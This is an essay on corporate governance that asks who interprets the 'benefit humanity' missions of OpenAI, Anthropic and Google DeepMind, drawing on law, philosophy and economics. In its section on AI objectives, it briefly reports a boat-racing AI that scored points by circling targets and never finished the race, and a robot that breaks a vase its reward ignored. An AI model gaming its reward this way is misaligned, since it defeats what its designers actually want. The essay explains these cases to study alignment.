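# Who decides what an AI organization's mission requires

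## The mission texts and the bodies that read them

Three leading developers of artificial intelligence (AI), OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, state that they exist to benefit humanity. OpenAI and Anthropic have written this mission into their founding documents. Google DeepMind, which belongs to Google's parent company Alphabet, states it on its website. None of the three statements includes instructions for what to do when people who accept it disagree about what it requires.

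For example, two directors of a company may disagree about when to release a newly trained model. One wants to release it at once because hospitals and laboratories would put it to good use within weeks. The other wants to wait three months because the tests for misuse are incomplete and nobody can recall a released model from everyone who has used it. Both accept the mission's sentence about benefiting humanity, and neither is thinking of the share price. Somebody has to decide what the mission requires here, and interpretive authority is the power to do so in a way that the other director, the staff and the investors must accept or act on. Who might hold it depends a good deal on what kind of text the mission is and what kind of organization has adopted it.

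### The wording and its legal force

Lévesque (2026), in *Public Good or Private Gain?*, quotes three of the four statements below. The fourth, the purpose clause from OpenAI's certificate of incorporation, comes from Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter*, in which a group of critics opposed OpenAI's plans to restructure. Founders file a certificate of incorporation with a state to create a corporation, and the certificate sets the corporation's purpose.

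| Organization | Wording | Where it stands |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | "to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity" | Certificate of incorporation |
| OpenAI | "Our primary fiduciary duty is to humanity" | OpenAI Charter, a published statement of principles from 2018 |
| Anthropic | "to responsibly develop and maintain advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity" | Certificate of incorporation |
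| Google DeepMind | "Our mission is to build AI responsibly to benefit humanity" | Company website |

OpenAI's certificate describes the mission as an outcome and leaves open who brings it about. In its Charter, OpenAI says it will also consider its mission fulfilled if its work helps others achieve that outcome. The Charter defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Anthropic and Google DeepMind instead describe an activity, building AI, and promise to do it responsibly. OpenAI's critics rely on this difference in their open letter, where they argue that OpenAI is trying to build AGI but that building AGI is not its mission.

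The two certificates have the firmest legal standing. OpenAI consists of a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, and the company it controls, OpenAI Group PBC. When OpenAI restructured, it signed the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025). Under the memorandum, both bodies have the same mission, stated in Article III of the company's certificate, and the nonprofit's directors must act "in support and furtherance" of it. OpenAI has worded its mission differently in its tax filings, where Fortune (2026) counted six changes in nine years, but the memorandum requires the directors to follow the version in the certificate.

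The Charter's best-known promise is that OpenAI will stop competing with, and start assisting, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to building AGI first. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) points out that this promise would bind the company only if it were in the company's certificate, which it is not. However, OpenAI agreed in the California memorandum that the company would publish the Charter as the principles for carrying out the mission, and Delaware's attorney general obtained a similar commitment. An attorney general could therefore object if OpenAI dropped the Charter. It is harder to say how much the commitment is worth, because the memorandum identifies the Charter by its web address, with no date or attached copy, which leaves room for argument about what happens if OpenAI edits the page. In April 2026 OpenAI also issued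 a newer set of principles, but the commitments to the attorneys general concern the Charter. Euronews (2026) found the same phrase about benefiting all of humanity in both texts, with much less emphasis on AGI in the new one.

The Charter also includes a "primary fiduciary duty" to humanity. A fiduciary duty is the legal duty to act with care and loyalty for another person or for a purpose, and a trustee or business partner who breaches one can lose everything gained by the breach. Latsonas (2026), in *The Punctilio of Humanity*, finds it hard to see how a duty owed to humanity at large could constrain anyone in that way.

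Anthropic's purpose clause has changed little, though Willison (2026) records a different ending in the 2021 certificate. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed to sell shares to the public, states the purpose in almost the same words. The purpose binds Anthropic's directors, but as one of several things they must weigh.

Google DeepMind's mission sentence has the least legal force. It appears on a web page, and no certificate of incorporation makes it the corporation's purpose. Google, the company's parent, featured its motto "Don't Be Evil" prominently in the prospectus for its 2004 initial public offering, and those words were not legally binding either (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*). Google DeepMind's executives may take the sentence seriously, but corporate law gives no one a claim if they do not.

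### Corporations, charities and trusts

An ordinary corporation, such as Alphabet, belongs to its stockholders. They elect a board of directors, which chooses the chief executive and oversees the senior managers, or officers, who hire and direct the staff. In an account of its own governance, Anthropic stresses that only stockholders may elect, remove or sue directors, so all the usual means of holding directors to account push them toward the stockholders' financial interests. Corporate lawyers have long disputed whether directors may nonetheless put other people first. The dispute becomes acute when somebody offers to buy the company. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at UC Berkeley, gave Ortutay the example of Twitter in 2022. In his view, Elon Musk's offer was so far above the valuation by the directors' advisers that rejecting it would have breached the directors' fiduciary duties, even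 if they had thought Musk was the wrong person to police public debate.

A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company whose directors must consider more than the stockholders' financial interests. Delaware, where both OpenAI and Anthropic are incorporated, requires directors to balance those interests with the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct and the specific public benefit named in its certificate. None of these automatically comes first, and Latsonas notes that Delaware's courts have not yet defined what the balance requires. If Twitter had been a PBC, its directors could have weighed the health of public debate against the price. Few PBCs trade on a stock exchange. Ortutay mentions the eyewear company Warby Parker, the insurer Lemonade and the software developer Veeva Systems, all much smaller than the two AI companies. OpenAI's certificate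 makes an exception to the usual balance by allowing directors to consider only the mission when safety and security are at issue.

OpenAI began as a nonprofit corporation, in which nobody owns shares and nobody may take the profits. Its original certificate and bylaws are attached to its *Initial Registration Form* (2017) for California's registry of charities. Under the certificate, the corporation has no stock, its property is "irrevocably dedicated" to its purposes, and whatever remains if it closes must go to another charity or to a government. OpenAI therefore had no stockholders to elect its directors. Under its first bylaws, the serving directors were the corporation's only members, and only members could elect or remove a director.

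OpenAI's founders organized it for charitable and educational purposes. A charitable purpose is one that the law recognizes as benefiting the public, and a charity must devote its assets to that purpose. The Californian documents use "public benefit corporation" as that state's charity law does, to mean a charitable nonprofit rather than a for-profit Delaware public benefit corporation (PBC).

A trust is an arrangement, not a company, in which trustees hold property under a document that sets out how they must use it. Most private trusts serve named people, such as the children of the person who set up the trust. A charitable trust serves a charitable purpose, with the public as its beneficiary. A purpose trust serves a stated purpose instead of named beneficiaries, so someone has to decide in advance who may complain if the trustees neglect that purpose.

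Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) is a purpose trust with five voting trustees, and its purpose mirrors the company's own. The trustees hold a special class of stock that lets them elect and remove directors, in principle a majority of the board, but they do not manage the company. One of those seats also requires the consent of a committee that the founders are likely to control. Morley, Berger and Simmerman, who helped draft the enforcement terms as Anthropic's outside counsel, explain in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* that the trust may be enforced by the company itself and by groups of stockholders who have held enough of the stock for long enough. Neither the public nor any official may enforce it, which is a little odd for a trust meant to keep humanity's interests in view.

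Donors and intended beneficiaries generally cannot go to court to have a charity run as they expected. That role belongs to the state attorney general, the state's chief legal officer. In Delaware the attorney general represents the beneficiaries of nonprofits, and the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) identifies them in OpenAI's case as "all of humanity". California's attorney general supervises charitable trusts and protects charitable assets, including those of nonprofits that incorporated in another state but do business in California. Both states therefore negotiated with OpenAI over its restructuring. These powers do not resolve Latsonas's doubt about what a duty to humanity contains, but they do give humanity a representative who can go to court.

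Attorneys general oversee charities, so their power over AI companies varies. They can act on OpenAI Group mainly through the Foundation that controls it and through the agreements that OpenAI made in 2025. Anthropic has no charity above it. Not For Private Gain reads the Delaware statute to mean that if the directors of a PBC with no charity above it grossly disregarded its mission, only stockholders would have recourse.

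### How OpenAI and Anthropic took their present form

OpenAI's founders incorporated it as a Delaware nonprofit in December 2015. OpenAI (2025) later told California's attorney general that they believed a public charity would be the most effective vehicle for the mission. By 2019 the organization expected to need billions of dollars, and it created a for-profit subsidiary, controlled by the nonprofit, that could offer investors capped returns. In December 2024 it proposed to make the business independent and leave the nonprofit to do philanthropy. It dropped that plan the following May, after the attorneys general of California and Delaware intervened. On October 28, 2025, the subsidiary became OpenAI Group PBC and the nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the Foundation appoints all the company's directors and received 26% of the stock in the restructuring,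 compared with roughly 27% for Microsoft and 47% for employees, former employees and other investors.

Anthropic has never been a nonprofit. In 2021, its certificate already named a specific public benefit, and its first investment documents provided for a Long-Term Benefit Committee, a forerunner of the LTBT. The company spent the next two years reworking that design with outside lawyers and created the trust's special stock when it closed its third large funding round in 2023. It submitted a confidential draft of its share offering to the US securities regulator in June 2026 and filed publicly on October 26. Its shares began trading on Nasdaq on November 19, after an offering that raised $81.3 billion, a record according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

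### The candidates

If the two directors with their unreleased model sat on the board of OpenAI Group, the people they could most easily turn to would be their fellow directors, including the chief executive, Sam Altman. The OpenAI Foundation's board appoints that board and can remove its members, though the two boards share most of their members. The Foundation also has a Safety and Security Committee (SSC), which can require safety measures, up to halting a release. Its chair, Zico Kolter, sits on the Foundation's board but not OpenAI Group's. According to Not For Private Gain (2026), Kolter testified in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that the committee had twice formally requested that a model be delayed.

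At Anthropic, a disagreement about what the mission requires could be settled by a board vote or by the chief executive, Dario Amodei, who is also a director. The trustees of the Long-Term Benefit Trust could replace some directors if they rejected those directors' reading of the mission. Anthropic's seven co-founders, who jointly control 50.1% of the general stockholder vote, could do the same for other seats. At Google DeepMind, the decision could fall to its executives or, above them, to Alphabet's management and board.

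Staff at all three companies also have views about what the mission requires, and they test and ship the model. Outside the companies, judges can rule on the question, but only if someone with the right to sue brings them a dispute. In OpenAI's case, the attorneys general of Delaware and California also have a say.

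## Why the words do not decide a contested case

The two directors who disagree about releasing their new model could reread the mission and still disagree. Their decision is a contested case, meaning that informed people who accept the same mission disagree about what it requires. Such cases arise because the mission is an underspecified objective, which means it does not rank the available actions in many of the cases it applies to. Four defects in the wording can cause this, and fixing one may not fix the others.

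### Ambiguity, vagueness, conflict and silence

Under OpenAI's certificate, AGI is to benefit "all of humanity". That phrase is ambiguous because it could mean that humanity gains on the whole or that every person gains. If AGI cured most cancers but also put some people out of work permanently, OpenAI would have succeeded on the first meaning and failed on the second.

A vague word may have a single meaning but no sharp boundary. Anthropic's purpose, for example, is the "long-term" benefit of humanity. A century is long-term and a week is not, but reasonable people could disagree about ten years. "Responsibly", which Anthropic and Google DeepMind both use, is even vaguer. We can resolve an ambiguity by choosing between two meanings, but resolving vagueness requires drawing a line somewhere, and any exact line will look arbitrary.

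Parts of a mission can also conflict even when every word is clear. Benefiting everyone is a reason to give as many people as possible access to a powerful model, but keeping them safe can be a reason to limit access to very few. A cheap, widely available model helps patients today, but its spread may leave people fifty years from now with dangers they had no chance to weigh.

Lastly, the mission statements do not specify means or probabilities. OpenAI's statement uses the word "ensure", but no developer can reduce the chance of harm to zero, and the certificate does not state what chance directors may accept. The clause that lets OpenAI's directors consider only the mission on questions of safety and security does not fill this gap, because it excludes the stockholders' financial interests, which the two directors were not considering anyway.

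### Open texture

Better drafting could remove some of these defects, but the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart gave reasons to think that it could never remove them all. His best-known example, in *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961), is a rule against taking vehicles into a park. The rule plainly covers cars, but it is much less clear whether it covers bicycles, roller skates or airplanes. Hart said that rules have an "open texture", meaning that however smoothly a rule works in ordinary cases, its application becomes uncertain at some point. Rules of interpretation reduce this uncertainty but do not end it, because they also consist of general words that need interpreting. Language in general may have the same feature, and the philosopher Friedrich Waismann argued that it necessarily does, as Thornton notes in *Closing In on Open Texture*.

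Hart traced the problem to two human handicaps. Rule-makers cannot foresee every combination of facts, and their aims are partly unsettled as a result. Whoever banned vehicles from the park had decided that quiet mattered more than driving there, but not whether it mattered more than a child's pleasure in an electric toy car. When a child brings one, somebody has to choose, and the choice makes the original aim more definite. OpenAI's founders were in a similar position in 2015. They had put the public ahead of private profit, but they had not weighed three months of medical research against an unfinished set of misuse tests, because no model had yet made that choice necessary.

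Lon Fuller, Hart's opponent in a 1958 exchange, went further. He imagined citizens who want to mount a working army truck in the park as a war memorial. The truck is clearly a vehicle, but the rule's purpose hardly seems to cover it. *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park* (Schauer 2008) describes Fuller's conclusion as the claim that a rule's language can never determine an outcome by itself. Even if that goes too far, mission texts have a problem, because everyone accepts many examples of "vehicle" and fewer of "benefit humanity."

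Hart's closest comparison is a law that requires an industry to charge a "fair rate". Everyone can recognize an extortionate rate or a ruinously low one, but most real cases lie in between, and Hart thought it a mistake to look for a single correct answer to them. Legislatures often appoint a body that knows the industry to set the details in advance. They can instead let people use their own judgment and have a court correct them afterwards, as negligence law does with "reasonable care", but later correction works poorly for an AI model that nobody can recall.

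### Goal ambiguity in public agencies

Government agencies have long had broad missions, and scholars of public administration have tried to measure how much room those missions leave. Young Han Chun and Hal Rainey did so in 2005 for 115 US federal agencies, defining goal ambiguity as the extent to which an organization's goals allow "leeway for interpretation". Lee's 2006 doctoral dissertation, which builds on their work, describes three of their types of goal ambiguity and how they measured each.

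| Type | What the goal leaves open | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| Directive | Which specific actions to take | Pages of rules the agency issued, divided by pages of statute it administers |
| Evaluative | Whether the agency is making progress | Share of performance indicators that are subjective or count work done instead of results |
| Priority | Which goal comes first | Number of long-term goals and annual targets, combined into one score |

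A fourth type, mission comprehension ambiguity, concerns how hard a mission statement is to understand. Chun and Rainey found the relationships they expected only for the other three types, which suggests that a mission can be easy to read and still give little guidance. The AI companies' missions are like this. The release dispute involves all three types in the table, because the directors do not know which action the mission calls for, how to tell later whether they chose well, or whether access comes before safety.

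Agencies that relied on government funding had more ambiguity of all three types than those that relied on fees or sales. Agencies working on complex problems had more directive and evaluative ambiguity. Those facing competing demands had more priority ambiguity, as expected, but, surprisingly, less directive ambiguity. Lee reports one possible explanation, which is that officials sometimes gain power by leaving a statute unclear and so write fewer rules to clarify it. If so, the page count is a doubtful measure, because it would fall in agencies where officials were exploiting the lack of clarity. The page count also had a correlation of only 0.29 with another measure of the same thing.

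Whether ambiguity makes an organization perform worse is harder to establish. In *Goals, Ambiguity, and Performance in U.S. Federal Programs and Agencies*, Jung (2009) scored 767 federal programs for ambiguity about their targets, timing and evaluation. Programs that scored as more ambiguous tended to get lower performance ratings from the White House budget office. However, the budget office gave programs credit for a clear purpose and valid goals, so part of this relationship was built into the ratings. Jung found the same pattern across 97 agencies when he measured performance by the share of program goals they achieved.

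The finding about fees and sales does not apply easily to AI companies. OpenAI and Anthropic have plenty of sales figures, but these measure business performance and are weak evidence of whether humanity is better off.

### Who decides about the missing things

Economists found the same problem in contracts. In his Nobel lecture, *Incomplete Contracts and Control*, Oliver Hart (2017) recalls that he and Sanford Grossman asked in 1983 why one firm would ever buy another instead of signing a contract with it. Economic theory at the time mostly assumed complete contracts, which provide for everything that could happen, but real contracts are badly worded and leave important things out. Hart and Grossman concluded that the critical question was who has the right to decide about the missing things. They called this the residual control right and argued that ownership consists of it.

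Hart's example is a power plant built beside a coal mine. The two firms sign a long contract for coal, but they cannot list in advance every impurity that might matter. Ten years later, the problem turns out to be ash. Coal with a lot of ash is cheaper to dig but more expensive to burn, and the contract does not rule it out. The mine's owner can therefore demand a high price for switching to cleaner coal, since the plant has no other supplier nearby. If the plant's owner had bought the mine at the start, it could have ordered the cleaner coal. But the mine's manager would then be an employee who needs permission to try anything new, and would have less reason to look for better ways of running the mine. Grossman and Hart (1986) and then Hart and John Moore (1990) built formal models of this trade-off, in which the best owner depends on whose investment matters more.

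In the release dispute, the model takes the place of the mine. Where the mission's wording doesn't settle whether to release it, whoever can order or stop the release decides. That decision also determines, for the time being, what the mission requires, even if the person who makes it writes nothing about the mission.

The comparison is limited because humanity, unlike the plant and the mine, cannot bargain when a gap appears or offer to pay for another three months of tests. The theory also assigns ownership to whoever will have the best reasons to invest, who may not be the best judge of what benefits humanity. According to VoxEU, Hart largely abandoned residual control rights in his later work because of an argument by the economists Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole about whether an ingenious enough contract could make up for what the parties cannot describe in advance. Nobody has written a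 mission that ingenious, so the practical question of who decides remains.

Having the right to decide is also different from being able to use it well. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, use Tirole and Philippe Aghion's distinction between formal authority, the right to choose, and real authority, the capacity to make the choice happen. A board may have formal authority over every release and still depend on its staff for everything it knows about the tests.

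### The comparison with objectives given to AI systems

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield mainly discuss how to align AI systems, that is, how to get them to do what people actually want. Designers often train a system with a reward function, a rule that assigns a value to each action in each situation. OpenAI once rewarded a system for scoring points in a boat-racing video game. The system scored well by repeatedly circling the same targets, and it never finished the race.

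Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that reward functions, like contracts, are incomplete, and for similar reasons. Designers cannot think of every situation, specifying a reward carefully takes a lot of work, and some of what people value is too hard to put in a form a machine can learn from. Sometimes designers expect to revise the reward later, much as firms expect to renegotiate a contract. They conclude that mistakes in the reward are routine and largely unavoidable. A mission statement is incomplete for most of these reasons too.

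The comparison fails because a reward function and a charter take effect in different ways. Suppose a robot earns a reward for carrying boxes across a room, and one day a vase stands in its path. The reward function has no term for vases, so the robot knocks the vase over. A human worker whose contract mentions only boxes will walk around it. She reads an unwritten term into the contract because she knows that other people would blame her, or make her pay, for breaking the vase. Training pushes a system toward whatever the reward function, as written, rewards. A charter has no effect until people read it, and they can ask what its founders meant, object to a colleague's reading and change their minds.

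This advantage depends on a shared sense of what is acceptable. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield give cases in which even a person would hesitate. The boxes might contain medical equipment that injured patients need at once, or the vase might be sacred to those patients. The release dispute resembles these harder cases more than the simple one, since no community has settled customs about releasing powerful AI. People also have their own interests, and a director can argue in good faith or use the argument to hide self-interest.

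The contrast is smaller for newer AI systems, because developers now give them many of their rules in ordinary language. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) treats the resulting uncertainty as a central obstacle to alignment. It reports some early success with two remedies borrowed from law: principles of interpretation that limit the system's discretion, and repeated redrafting of the rules.

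Another result in the economics of contracts, which applies to both people and machines, is that rewarding only what is easy to measure harms work on everything else. Teachers whose pay depends on test scores may teach to the test, so a fixed salary can be better. An AI company can measure its revenue every day but can hardly measure its benefit to humanity, so strong rewards for revenue could draw its managers away from the mission even if none of them decided to abandon it.

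### An invented case with numbers

Suppose the directors agree on all the facts about their model. It will be useful for twelve months, until a better one replaces it, and will save 5,000 lives a month by speeding up medical research. There is a 1-in-10,000 chance that attackers will use it to shut down power and water systems, killing 100 million people. Three more months of tests and repairs would cut that chance to 1 in 100,000.

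The company could also restrict access to research institutes in countries whose parliaments have debated the danger and voted to accept it. This would save 20,000 lives. The chance of an attack would stay at 1 in 10,000, but in this version an attack could reach only those countries, where it would kill 20 million people.

| Option | Lives saved by research | Chance of disaster | Deaths in a disaster | Expected deaths | Expected net lives saved |
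|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release now | 60,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 100 million | 10,000 | 50,000 |
| Delay three months | 45,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 100 million | 1,000 | 44,000 |
| Restrict access | 20,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 20 million | 2,000 | 18,000 |

Expected deaths are the chance of a disaster multiplied by the number of people it would kill. A director who thinks that benefiting humanity means saving as many lives as possible on average will subtract expected deaths from the lives saved and release the system now.

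Another director takes "ensure" or "responsibly" to mean that avoiding catastrophe comes first, so she will choose the delay, which makes a disaster ten times less likely but loses 6,000 lives in expectation. A third director thinks that a company working for all of humanity may not expose people to mass death without their agreement, so he will restrict access, the only option under which everyone in danger lives in a country that has agreed to it. All three readings are defensible, and no sentence in the certificates rules any of them out.

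Each reading also leaves questions open. If avoiding the worst case means limiting the size of a disaster rather than its likelihood, restricted access beats delay, and never releasing the model beats both. The director who relies on consent has to explain why a parliament's vote binds the citizens who opposed it. Under the first reading, the answer depends on the initial chance of a disaster, which nobody can measure well. If the tests would always make a disaster ten times less likely, release and delay save the same number of lives on average when that chance is 1 in 6,000, and delay saves more when it is higher. Two directors who both want to maximize expected lives could therefore disagree just because one puts the chance at 1 in 10,000 and the other at 1 in 5,000.

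### Whether vagueness is useful

Founders can have good reasons to leave a mission vague. One is that they will know more later. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield note that parties sometimes leave a contract incomplete on purpose, because they plan to renegotiate or expect a better-informed third party to fill the gap. Another is that broad wording can hold a coalition together. A cautious researcher and an impatient investor can both support a mission to benefit humanity, but they might never agree on a rule about release dates. In *A conceptual framework for analysis of goal ambiguity in public organizations*, Rainey and Jung review literature on public agencies that attributes both good and bad effects to ambiguous goals.

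Critics reply that a mission this broad can justify anything. The company can defend a release as help for patients, a delay as caution, and restricted access as some of each. Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, add that it is hard to give the right incentives to mission guardians, people or bodies who do not answer to investors and have the power to put the mission ahead of investors' interests. A company can pay managers for hitting a definite profit target, but it cannot reward guardians for pursuing the benefit of society well, because that goal is "inevitably open-ended".

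A mission to benefit humanity rules out some actions. No one could honestly say that humanity benefits when a company sells its model to a group planning an attack on a water system, or hides a failed safety test to protect a share offering. Critics who say the mission can justify anything therefore go too far, but they are right about the decisions that matter most commercially. Honest people differ on when to release a model and whom to sell it to, and a company can usually find a respectable reason for the more profitable answer.

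Much therefore depends on who interprets the mission where its words are unclear. H.L.A. Hart defended leaving questions open so that officials could settle them later with better information, but he assumed that the officials would not profit from the answer. That assumption fails if the people interpreting the mission own stock in the company. If they own none, nothing rewards them for interpreting it well, which is Fried and Reiter's worry. Courts can also build up precedents that make a rule a little more definite with each decision. Company boards rarely publish their reasons, so a mission can remain as vague after ten years of decisions as it was at the start.

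### Whether more specific wording would help

Clearer wording does help people apply a rule in the same way. In *Legal Clarity and Impartiality*, Nilsson and Nistotskaya (2025) asked 885 current and former government officials from 33 countries to decide on a permit for an attic apartment. Half read the zoning rule in plain language, and half read it in legal style, with passive verbs, negatives, nested clauses and a Latin phrase. Only one of the four possible decisions was correct. It was chosen by 59% of those who read the plain version and 49% of those who read the legal version.

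The ten-point gain is worth having, but about four in ten officials still got the answer wrong with the clearer text. The experiment also tested whether officials could find what the rule already required, whereas the directors' mission does not settle the matter, however plainly someone writes it.

A more specific mission would settle some cases in advance. H.L.A. Hart thought this worked well where one feature of an act nearly always outweighs everything else. A law can forbid killing and list a few exceptions, for example, but it cannot list every precaution a careful person should take, because the right precaution depends on what else is at stake. He warned that where circumstances vary that much, an exact rule settles future cases "in the dark". A founder who had written in 2015 either that the company must publish all its models or that it must publish none would have made such a rule.

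Some specific terms would still be worth writing, such as a rule that ranks safety above access or one that forbids the release of a model that fails a named test. Founders also have a legal reason to be precise, because courts will not uphold some trusts whose purposes are too uncertain. They could also tie a duty to a particular event, as OpenAI did when it promised in its Charter to assist a rival that comes close to building AGI, although somebody must then decide whether the event has happened.

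A numerical limit has the same weakness. Suppose the founders had forbidden the release of any model with more than a 1-in-50,000 chance of causing mass deaths. On the figures in the invented case, only the three-month delay would comply. But a director who wanted to release at once could argue that the true chance was 1 in 100,000, and no test the company could run before release would prove them wrong.

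## Interpreting a mission, changing it, and choosing who interprets it

If no test can prove a director wrong about the chance of a disaster, the outcome depends on who can overrule that director. Suppose OpenAI Group's board reads the mission as favoring speed and votes to release the new model immediately. The Safety and Security Committee could reject that reading and halt the release. An attorney general could ask a court to hold OpenAI to its mission. The company could rewrite its certificate to rank safety above access, or the Foundation could replace the directors with people who would rather wait. This example involves five separate powers, though it is easy to call them all "control of the mission".

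| Power | What its holder can do | Who holds it at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Interpret first | Decide what the mission requires before anyone else does | The company's executives and board |
| Review | Accept or reject someone else's interpretation | The Safety and Security Committee, on safety and security; a court, if someone sues |
| Enforce | Bring a complaint and ask for an order | Mainly the attorneys general of California and Delaware |
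| Amend | Change the words | The company's board and stockholders, after notice to the attorneys general |
| Appoint or remove | Choose who interprets | The Foundation's board |

A body can hold one of these powers without holding the others. The committee can stop a release but cannot dismiss a director. Not For Private Gain describes the Foundation as having the sole power to appoint the company's directors. However, the existing directors may release the model before the Foundation replaces them. A court that dismisses a complaint may have found only that the wrong person sued, without deciding whether the board read the mission correctly.

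### Duties, privileges, powers and immunities

Lawyers have a more exact vocabulary for these differences. Wesley Hohfeld, an early twentieth-century American legal scholar, broke complicated legal arrangements down into simple relations between two parties about one act. Roberto Tallarita's *Hohfeld in the Boardroom* (2026) applies this scheme to the long argument about what companies are for.

A duty is something a person must do, and someone else has a right to have it done. OpenAI has a duty to keep the Charter published, for example, because it promised California's attorney general that the company would. A privilege is the freedom to do something without breaching a duty to anyone. Tallarita imagines a manager who may build a cleaner, more expensive factory but does not have to, because neither the stockholders nor the neighbors have a right to insist on either choice. A power is the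 ability to change someone's legal position, as the Foundation does when it removes a company director. An immunity is protection from another person's power. The Foundation's directors have an immunity against investors in OpenAI Group, who cannot dismiss them because a nonprofit has no stockholders.

Tallarita finds that managers mostly have a broad privilege in matters of corporate purpose, limited at the edges by particular duties and by other people's powers, although people usually discuss purpose as a duty. A strict duty works only where the choices are few and someone can easily check which one is right. For example, once a Delaware board has decided to sell its company for cash, it must take the best offer, and a court can compare the bids. It is just as easy to check whether OpenAI has published the Charter, but harder to check whether releasing a model three months early benefits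 humanity.

The legal scholar Andrew Gold has suggested that directors can have real duties even if each director reaches a different conclusion about what those duties contain. Tallarita replies that a duty whose content depends on the interpretation of the person who bears it "is nothing but a privilege". If Tallarita is right, OpenAI's directors have a duty to further the mission only insofar as someone else can tell them that they have misread it. That goes slightly too far, because a director who takes a bribe or votes without looking at the test results does wrong on any reading of the mission. But it is hard to see what the duty adds when honest, well-informed directors disagree about what the mission requires.

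In practice, it matters whether directors are required to do something or only allowed to. Some US states expressly allow directors who are selling a company to consider employees and other affected people. Tallarita and two co-authors found in 2021 that corporate leaders generally did not use this freedom to negotiate any protection for them. Tallarita doubts that this was because those people needed none. He recommends giving managers more freedom only if others can verify their good intentions, or if the freedom comes with enforceable duties or opposing powers.

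### Hoadly's argument

A bishop made a similar argument about the church three centuries earlier. As Bishop of Bangor, in *The Nature of the Kingdom, or Church, of Christ*, a sermon preached before King George I in 1717, Benjamin Hoadly denied that any human being had final authority over the consciences of Christians. His reasoning was roughly this:

1. Whoever makes laws that others must obey is, to that extent, their king.
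2. If someone has absolute authority to interpret a law, people must obey it in whatever sense that person gives it.
3. Imposing a sense on an old law is therefore the same thing as making a new one.
4. So the absolute interpreter is the real lawgiver, and "not the Person who first wrote, or spoke" the law.
5. Only Christ can make laws for the church, and he has not intervened since to correct anyone's interpretation of them.
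6. So nobody in the church can have absolute authority to interpret those laws.

The first four steps apply to any text. Hoadly added that the interpreters rule whether or not they agree with the lawgiver. The people who wrote OpenAI's Charter in 2018 are rather like Hoadly's absent king. Some have left the company, and writing the text gave none of them authority to correct a board that misunderstands it.

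The sermon started a controversy in which 53 writers produced more than 200 tracts, according to CCEL, an online library of Christian texts. In *Defence of Church Principles*, the clergyman William Law answered a related argument of Hoadly's by objecting that parents, masters and princes all have authority, though not absolute authority.

Hoadly, the Bishop of Bangor, had already allowed for something similar outside religion. He conceded that in ordinary government people other than the legislators may interpret the laws, because the legislators can see how the laws are being interpreted and take the job back. His argument therefore concerns only interpreters whom nobody can correct, and it applies to a company's board only if the board is one of them.

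H.L.A. Hart questioned the third step, in the same chapter as his example of vehicles in the park. He compared a final court to the scorer in a game. The scorer's rulings may be final, but the scorer is still supposed to apply a scoring rule, and the players can sensibly complain that a ruling was wrong. They would be playing a different game if the score were whatever the scorer liked. This is a good answer where most cases are clear, because everyone can see when the scorer has made a mistake. It is much weaker for a mission to benefit humanity, because informed people disagree about what would count as a mistake in a contested case. A board that was trying hard to apply the mission could therefore be difficult to distinguish from one that was deciding however it liked.

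### Interpreters who answer to someone else

If another body can reject a board's reading of the mission on some matter, the board is not a lawgiver in Hoadly's sense on that matter. When the Safety and Security Committee overrules OpenAI Group's board, the committee has the last word unless somebody can review its decision. How closely the reviewer looks also matters, because a court that steps in only when no sensible person could have agreed with the board leaves the board free to choose any sensible reading, and in a contested case only sensible readings are in dispute.

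The threat of removal works differently, because someone who can remove a director does not have to offer a better interpretation of the mission. Jesse Fried, one of the critics who doubted that anyone could give mission guardians the right incentives, told Gioino (2026), in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*, that guardians will back off if investors strongly dislike their plans and can remove them. This restrains the guardians, but it pulls them toward the investors' view of the mission, which may not be the right one. Removal also comes too late if the organization has already released a model that nobody can recall. At OpenAI, most of the people who can remove directors would have to remove themselves. The *OpenAI Report Card*, which critics published in October 2026, reports that only two of the Foundation's 11 directors do not also sit on the company's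 board.

A board could also follow its own precedents. Suppose it delayed a model because the tests for biological misuse were incomplete, and published that reason. If it later released a similar model with similar gaps in the tests, people would ask what had changed. The precedent would really limit the board if a court could hold it to its earlier reasoning. If nobody can, the board also decides whether the two models were similar, and the precedent does little more than make it embarrassing to change course.

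### Reading a mission and rewriting it

Reinterpreting a mission differs in practice from changing its words, although Hoadly thought that imposing a new sense on a law was the same as making a new law. If a board reads its mission in a surprising way, a critic or a later board can still quote the words against that reading, but they lose that argument if the company deletes the words.

OpenAI's tax filings show how a mission can change a few words at a time. As a nonprofit, OpenAI had to describe its mission or main activities to the US tax authority every year. Willison (2026), in *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement*, compared the descriptions for 2016 to 2024 and found six different wordings.

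| Tax year | What OpenAI wrote or changed |
|---|---|
| 2016 | Aims to advance "digital intelligence" for "humanity as a whole", free from any need for financial return, and to share its plans openly |
| 2018 | Drops the sentences about openness and working with a larger community |
| 2020 | Drops "as a whole" |
| 2021 | Aims to build general-purpose AI, and to develop safe AI itself instead of helping the world to do so |
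| 2022 | Adds "safely" before "benefits humanity" |
| 2024 | Replaces the whole text with one sentence about ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity |

None of these edits amended OpenAI's certificate, because a tax filing cannot do that. But the tax authority can use the description to judge whether a nonprofit is keeping to its mission and deserves its exemption, so the words had some legal weight. OpenAI could have kept the sentence about openness and still published less of its research, by arguing that secrecy had turned out to be better for humanity. After deleting the sentence, OpenAI no longer had to make that argument to anyone who quoted its latest filing.

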